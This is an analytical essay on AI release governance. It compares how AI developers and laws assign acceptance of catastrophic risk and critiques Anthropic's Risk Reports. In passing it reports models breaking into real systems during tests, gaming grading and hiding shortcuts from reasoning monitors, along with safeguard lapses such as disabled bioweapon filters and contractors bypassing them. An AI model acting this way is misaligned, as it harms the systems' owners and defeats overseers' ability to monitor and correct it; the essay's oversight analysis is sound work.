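Someone independent should challenge the case before the signer decides. QinetiQ was formally independent, but nobody had made its role clear, and it asked no difficult questions. A challenger who must list the strongest reasons to refuse would be harder to ignore, and the list would be a record showing if they hadn't read the file. The laboratory research suggests choosing someone whose opinion the signer can't guess. Recorded dissent, as at NASA, serves a similar purpose after the debate has ended.

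How an organisation reviews decisions afterwards may matter most. If it examines only the ones that end badly, signers will reasonably conclude that luck and thorough paperwork are what they need. It could instead review a random sample of signed acceptances, including those where nothing went wrong, and check whether the reasoning was sound and the smaller predictions came true. Reviewers would have to look at the work as well as the paperwork, as the observers in Texas did. They should also judge an honest "we don't know" less harshly than a confident guess, or signers will stop writing it.

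A large organisation could test much of this without waiting for accidents. It could randomly choose whether to bring the signer in at the start or the end of each project, then count the hazards that engineers removed before the signature. If engineers removed more hazards when the signer joined early, that would be the first direct evidence that signing can make people look harder. If early involvement only made the files longer, the organisation could stop asking for the extra paperwork.

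## Who decides on release at AI companies, and what the law requires

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision about releasing a model, either alone or with one colleague. Other leading developers are vaguer about who decides. Laws in Europe and three American states now cover how these companies judge catastrophic risks, but none seems to require a named person to accept those risks.

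### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its decisions on a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. The current version of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

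For each kind of threat, the report has to describe the risk that remains after safeguards and say whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. This resembles the FDA's judgement about a drug, which also has no upper limit on risk, except that here the AI company makes the judgement itself.

NASA requires one accountable person for each risk acceptance. At Anthropic, both the chief executive and the officer who interprets its policy must approve a release, and the policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between them. Either one can presumably stop a release, which is a useful check if the officer can safely oppose the chief executive. But the officer also proposes changes to the policy and receives complaints that colleagues are breaking it. Staff can complain to another executive instead, and a board member is among those who receive any complaint about the officer.

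After approving a Risk Report, the two executives send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board. Normally the executives only have to inform these bodies, but both must explicitly approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk already posed by other developers' models. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, and the terrorist needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would achieve little while the other four remain on sale. If all five reason this way, all five models stay on sale, and nobody has accepted the combined risk.

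Requiring higher approval for this argument therefore makes sense. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The weakness is that the kind of argument determines who must approve the decision, whereas in American weapons programmes the size of the risk does. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the executives could approve the report themselves by writing that the model's benefits to medicine outweigh that risk. They would need the board and the trust if they wrote instead that rivals would impose nearly the same risk anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose power this rule limits, makes "judgment calls" on what the policy means and so may well decide whether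 the rule applies.

A Risk Report also covers many models at once and doesn't accompany each release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish one within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The officer is supposed to approve relevant decisions before then, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal use, but outsiders learn the reasoning only after the exposure has begun. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must reassess whether such decisions still seem reasonable. Few of the organisations in earlier sections do this unless something has gone wrong.

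Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by machines seems to have doubled the pace of progress. In other cases, a review is required only if the trust demands one, which it can do at any time. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

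The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so the executives will usually have approved the report before reading the comments. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier, so that it finishes before the board and the trust consider the report. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not on whether its decisions were sound.

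### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, comes closest among the leading developers' documents to the language of formal risk acceptance. It makes "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, responsible for "accepting any residual risks" and for deciding whether to release.

A Safety Advisory Group first reviews the tests and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles any disagreement among them. Leadership can also decide without the group, which may not block a decision by delaying it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

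At NASA, engineers who object to a launch are paid from a separate budget, and a project can't waive their requirements without their agreement. OpenAI's advisers have neither protection, and the person they might need to contradict chooses them and can replace them within a year. OpenAI also doesn't require a more senior signer for a larger risk, so the chief executive could apparently designate a subordinate to accept a risk of any size.

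OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "High" capability, which would significantly worsen an existing kind of threat, needs these safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development. OpenAI sets no numerical limit for either level, so the decision depends heavily on what the signer considers sufficient.

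OpenAI may also require weaker safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic relies on approval by its board and its trust for decisions based on the same argument. A developer could easily require both this approval and OpenAI's conditions.

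In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the law. OpenAI describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new one sets out an "acceptance determination", which works roughly as follows:

- Before release, automated tests check whether the model may have reached a new tier of dangerous capability.
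- Experts examine the result by other means, such as trying to misuse the model themselves.
- The company judges the scale and probability of the harm that could remain despite its safeguards, and adds a safety margin.
- If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model without further safeguards.
- If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may release the model, and it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold".

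The last step resembles the conditions that the drone company's director attached to her acceptance, which lapsed automatically at the second battery fire. When OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined its justification, it must reassess the risk and update its report for models under European law. It does not have to withdraw the model in the meantime. The framework also contains no promise to publish the conditions, so outsiders may not be able to tell when one has been met.

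A bigger gap is that the capability tiers measure hazard but not risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it could help someone with basic training create a known threat, and the third if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI doesn't say how much risk it would accept at either tier once its safeguards are in place. It has no tiers yet for manipulation of the public, because it considers its approach exploratory. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, which is a sensible way to handle inconclusive tests.

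The document's section on responsibility names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for American law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for European law. Readers must consult the older framework to learn which person decides.

That framework is out of date by OpenAI's own account. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

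There has also been a dispute over who assesses the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They should give whoever signs off on a release better evidence, and their agreements with OpenAI cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

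### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks the other three companies published in 2025 reveal less about who decides. Google DeepMind's September framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a "critical capability level", and an appropriate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. A reader can't tell who sits on that body or whether anyone could overrule its members.

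Meta's framework, from February 2025, left the decision to senior decision-makers, who would hear from internal and outside experts. Meta would stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and no safeguard could prevent this. The word "uniquely" makes marginal risk part of the criterion, so if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither model would meet it.

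In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the most precise criteria. It planned to give each area of risk an "owner", and it set numerical limits, which it called risk acceptance criteria. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

Such numbers have the advantage that anyone with the test can check them, but passing is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model answers 5% of forbidden questions at random, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also gave no reason to think a model that lies 49% of the time is safe to release.

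| Developer | Main criterion | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Benefits justify the remaining risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
| OpenAI (2025) | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive or a designated person; the board may reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Adequate safety case for each critical capability | An appropriate governance body |
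| Meta (2025) | Whether the model would enable, or significantly help with, a catastrophe | Senior decision-makers |
| xAI (2025) | Numerical scores on tests | Planned "owners" for each area of risk |

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to the company.

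Commitment 4 of that chapter covers risk acceptance. A company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

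The steps come in the same order as in a weapons programme or a reactor licence, but the company chooses the criterion. The Code has no equivalent of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. A company could set a lax criterion, meet it and proceed, unless the European Commission's AI Office objected to the criterion itself.

Commitment 8 has companies assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level. Each risk must have an owner, someone else must support and monitor the owners, the board or a similar body must oversee them, and another function must check that the system works. The Code suggests suitable posts, such as a head of research as an owner and a chief risk officer as a monitor. It comes closer than any of the American laws to requiring a named person, but an owner might manage biological risks all year without ever having to accept them in writing or sign for a release.

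The Code also requires companies to send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold, and how they decided to go ahead. OpenAI's description of its written justification follows this wording closely. The Code has therefore changed at least what one developer writes down, though most of these reports are seen only by the regulator.

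Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out these processes.

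With each new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The Act protects staff who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation.

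The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. HSE also uses a figure of 50 deaths, but attaches a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California specifies only the severity and lets each company decide what likelihood is acceptable.

Because the law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague one. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most explicit procedures, keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI designates its governance framework as the one California requires and leaves practices that go beyond the law to its older safety policy. The most detailed promises about who decides may therefore be harder to enforce than the rest, although OpenAI's legal document refers readers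 to the older policy for those details.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required each company to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The governor negotiated a version closer to California's, without the ban on release.

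Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could check whether the right people approved a release and what those people had read before approving it. But the Nimrod and surgical checklist cases give reason to worry that auditors will mainly check whether the paperwork is complete.

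A company could comply with all three state laws by describing a committee that reviews each release. If a disaster followed, investigators would know the procedure but might not know who had accepted the risk.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Developers mostly agree on which subjects a framework should cover. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the shared elements, but notes that each company handles them differently.

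In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the companies could have scored much higher by adopting each other's better practices. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative limit on risk.

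The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published the same month, covered more than the frameworks. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, but the grades came from independent experts, who assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received Ds.

A low score shows that a framework lacks features experts in other industries expect, not that the company's models are dangerous. A company can also improve its score by writing a better document without changing how it makes decisions. Both assessments came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so they provide little evidence about the current version.

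### The case for discretion

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Its main argument for now keeping more discretion is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protection would set the pace and the more careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

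This argument may be right, but it resembles a request for an exemption. A reactor company that says a rule costs it far more than it costs its rivals has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while Anthropic has to persuade only its own executives, board and trust. Anthropic also benefits commercially if they agree, and the evidence about what rivals would do is usually poor.

Its technical argument is stronger. Tests of AI models become outdated quickly, and a fixed test can miss a new danger or block a harmless model. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a plan for its board to approve tests in advance because the best tests changed too often. It also found that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve their methods. It now considers a fixed list of safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue.

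Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a response to shortcomings it had found in more than two years of using the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, countered in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that people relied on when making important decisions.

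A company may reserve the right to change a promise and still mislead people who thought it was firm. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Anthropic publishes every change with a list of differences, which is far better than changing the rules quietly, but it can still rewrite a requirement instead of seeking a waiver.

Discretion can also lead to caution. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of another kind on hold, Axios reported. Someone writing a rigid rule might not have anticipated the problem that led to the pause.

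None of these arguments justifies being vague about who decides. A company can change its tests every month and still record who accepted the risk, on what evidence and over whose objections. For now, the people who accept these risks work for the companies that profit from the release. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, probably by governing all the relevant companies at once.

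## What AI companies' risk decisions have recorded so far

Anthropic published a Risk Report in February 2026 and another in August. Together they are probably the fullest public account any AI developer has given of the dangers it has decided to accept. Each covers all the company's models, including those only its staff use, and rates the risk of catastrophe in words.

### From "very low" to "low"

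The February report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The August report covers the situation on 15 July, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2.

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| A model abuses its access to an organisation's systems | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research dangerously fast | Very low | Low |
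| A small group makes a known chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| A better-resourced group makes a new one | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

These words are hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that "low" and "very low" have strict definitions and would lean towards "medium" for the first threat. For new weapons, however, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one, a 1–10% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or not. With ten such groups, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade.

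Britain's Health and Safety Executive would not call that low. Extending the line through its limit for accidents that kill 50 people to one that kills 10 million gives a limit of one in a billion a year. The bottom of Anthropic's range is 5,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, because HSE never meant its line for pandemics and Anthropic's models would be responsible for only part of the danger. But nobody has shown that this "low" risk is tolerable.

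### Why the misalignment rating changed

The first threat in the table is misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this threat because of incidents in which AI models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

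*Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. For each, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The drone company's engineers estimated casualties the same way, but Anthropic mostly uses words instead of numbers. For the misalignment it already knows about, it rates the probability as high, the expected harm as low and the unstopped share as low. No one can calculate from these ratings whether the overall risk is "low" or "very low".

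Most of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving evidence. If so, the lack of evidence for serious misalignment is reassuring. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice its models might have had internet access in about 141,000 test runs until similar trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident that supports him. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a real company's system during a test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, while collecting transcripts for outside reviewers. In the February report, which was mainly about Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its security monitoring had detected no incident that could conceivably involve a seriously misaligned goal. That may have been accurate, but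 it covered only what the company had detected.

The August report does contain a record of disagreement, in Mythos 5's review of the draft. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code for the review, which took 24 minutes, and published the result. The review describes the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticises one section as more reassuring than the full record supports, and criticises the company for completely redacting an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but, for lack of time, published the report without addressing them in more detail. Readers aren't told who the senior people were or what they argued, whereas the two NASA officials who opposed launching Discovery signed their objections.

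### The model that Anthropic kept

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, though not necessarily for safety reasons. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's staff already used Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data.

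The more important decision was therefore to let the staff use it. Anthropic reviewed the model first and began with a limited trial where it had better controls, which is more than the law requires. But according to Mowshowitz, this review was much shorter than the one before a public release, consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. One of Anthropic's tests measures how often a model can diagnose the company's past technical problems. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

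### The benefits of having Anthropic

In February, Anthropic concluded that its work so far did "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The determination is two sentences long. In the first, the company judges the risks to be low, with a caveat about how its work may speed up AI development generally. In the second, it attributes the benefits to "keeping our company in position" to do useful things. The second sentence contains an unfinished clause beginning with "while", as if someone had cut a qualification. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, but the determination names nobody and is worded only as what "we believe".

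Anthropic lists benefits including discounts of 70–75% for non-profits, software connections that more than 10,000 scientists had used in four weeks, published safety methods, and advice to lawmakers. Some of these are real benefits. But Anthropic asks whether the world is better off with it as a leading AI company, whereas the FDA asks what a particular drug does for the patients who take it. Anthropic's answer would be much the same for almost any model it wanted to release. Like Janet Woodcock's remark at the FDA that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", this reasoning is weak because it is about the company rather than the product.

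Anthropic acknowledged in February that it would have to rely more on this part of its case if the risks rose. In August it rated the risks higher and reached the same conclusion. Its new list of benefits included delaying the wide release of a powerful model, Mythos Preview, and supporting state safety laws. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the claims but points out that the company can't be objective about them.

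### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February rating for automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic asked employees whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the least worrying answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so the answers are a poor basis for calling a risk "very low".

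Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this, so it left the objection out of an updated version. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have steered people, because one question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

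For this review, METR could read the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring the pace of research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. In February, Anthropic's executives could not have known how those months of use would go. They seem to have been right about the risk, but they accepted it on evidence that wouldn't have convinced an independent reviewer.

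### What outsiders saw in August

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report came out. METR reviewed two sections anyway and published its reviews about ten and twelve weeks later.

For the first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could again have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

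METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It saw a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic believed that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. This disagreement matters because crossing the threshold can make an outside review compulsory, and Anthropic currently decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

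### Eleven months without filters

Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters, which it calls classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, the filters did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but often not thoroughly enough to stop even the less capable attackers the filters were meant to block.

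The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger.

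That is probably right, partly because most of the conversations were short. But Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have been hired to do this kind of exercise, and it checked the conversations from these exercises least. If three of the 378 had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 22% chance of including at least one of them.

Of the four histories in the first section, this looks most like the one where nobody knew. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Whoever applied the setting to the contractors' platforms may have known that it disabled the filters there, in which case the danger was known but had no owner. Either way, no one with authority accepted the risk. The setting worked like a waiver that nobody had requested, with no stated reason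 and no end date. The executives who approved the February report approved safeguards that did not fully exist, much as the shuttle manager Glynn Lunney approved a waiver for a seal he thought had a working backup.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this and for changing its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". It also rightly inferred that there are now more likely to be similar gaps it doesn't know about. One had already turned up on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic learned, only because an outsider told it, that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using them for other purposes. For about two weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic stopped this within 90 minutes of learning of it.

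### Changing the rule instead of waiving it

Anthropic has no public equivalent of NASA's waivers, which leave the requirement in force. Usually it changes the policy instead.

Anthropic came closest to keeping a record of departures from its policy in October 2024, when it listed several ways it had fallen short during the policy's first year. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late, and nobody had asked permission before missing the deadline. Some tests had also not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal in every case. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which may have been sensible.

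In a more troubling case, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against model theft, on 14 May 2025. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees working for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Anthropic described the amendment as minor. It may have been, since stopping a skilled employee from stealing anything is very hard. But outsiders can't tell from the amendment whether the company's security would have met the old wording. In a waiver request, Anthropic would have had to answer that question, estimate the added risk and state whether it ever meant to comply.

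In February 2026 the company gave up a much larger commitment. On the 10th it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped its promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did. Its main reason, as the previous section described, was that if it paused alone, less careful companies would set the pace. If it had instead granted itself an exception, it would have had to name the model concerned, and the promise would still have applied to the next one.

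Three months after that, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold had covered a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company reported that its models did not meet the new threshold. It also reported that they might give such attackers significant help, which means they could well have met the old threshold.

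Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he argues that the bar for doing so should be much higher when a release is pending, and that a company should sometimes accept the consequences of a rule it has come to consider foolish. He now expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will find a way to change the threshold or ignore it.

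Anthropic does announce each new version of its rules and has published marked-up copies of most of them, though not of the February 2026 rewrite, so it doesn't hide the changes. A careful reader can work out that the change to the weapons threshold probably mattered. But an amendment relaxes the rule for every later model and never expires, whereas a waiver for one model would at least have forced the company to make its case again for the next.

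### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical abilities in cyberattacks, Axios reported. It later concluded that the model did have them, and has since released it as GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated must have accepted whatever risk remained after the safeguards. The public can't judge how large that risk was from the capability level alone.

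Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google also described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers read to catch misbehaviour. The model then discussed shortcuts less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

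Anthropic made a similar mistake repeatedly. In August it estimated that grading could have influenced the reasoning in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once it had thought the problem was nearly fixed, then found another source. Together the two disclosures suggest that a signer should trust a model's written reasoning less, which is more useful to know than a general assurance that the risk is low. They don't identify a signer, so outsiders can't tell who at Google weighed this problem before the release.

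### Doubts that reached the press

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

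The news report shows that the disagreement is about more than how to word a rating, but it can't show how widespread these doubts are or how good the evidence for them is. If the companies recorded dissent as NASA does, the executives deciding on a release would have to answer each objection, and investigators could later check whether they had.

Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic told Axios that doing so would not make a model safe. Its handling of Model 2 illustrates the problem, because employees were using that model heavily after a much shorter review than a public release would have required.

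## What a signed acceptance for an AI release would require

A developer could write an acceptance for an AI model much like the one the imaginary drone company's director signed for its batteries. Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to sell a model, Heron, that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Heron could help hospitals repair their computer systems, but also help criminals break into them.

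### Heron's record

Larkfield's engineers start with one scenario. A criminal group gets past the filters that should stop Heron from helping with attacks, shuts down a hospital's computers for several days, and patients die. The engineers estimate that:

- 10 to 50 groups a year would try to use Heron this way,
- 1% to 10% of those groups would get past the filters,
- for 2% to 10% of the groups that got past, Heron would turn a failed attack into a successful one.

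Multiplying the low figures gives 0.002 attacks a year, or one every 500 years. The high figures give one every two years. Larkfield's board has set a limit of one such attack a century, which lies inside that range, so nobody can honestly certify that Heron meets it.

Larkfield therefore decides to sell Heron only to organisations whose identity it has checked. The engineers think at most one criminal group a year would pass the check, and perhaps only one every five years. With the other estimates unchanged, the range becomes one attack every 25,000 years to one every 100 years, which just meets the limit.

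| Entry | Heron | Could a developer complete it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Criminals use Heron to shut down a hospital, and patients die | Yes |
| Evidence | Outside testers tried 600 times in ten days to get past the filters and succeeded 12 times | Yes |
| Gaps | Criminals have more than ten days. The figure for how much Heron helps comes from a survey of 12 experts, because nobody has measured it | Yes |
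| Estimated risk | One attack every 100 to 25,000 years | Only roughly |
| Criterion | At most one attack a century on average | It could choose a number, but no regulator has set one |
| Safeguards | Filters, identity checks, monitoring of accounts | Yes |
| People exposed | Hospital patients everywhere, including in countries where Larkfield has no customers | It could list them but not get their agreement |
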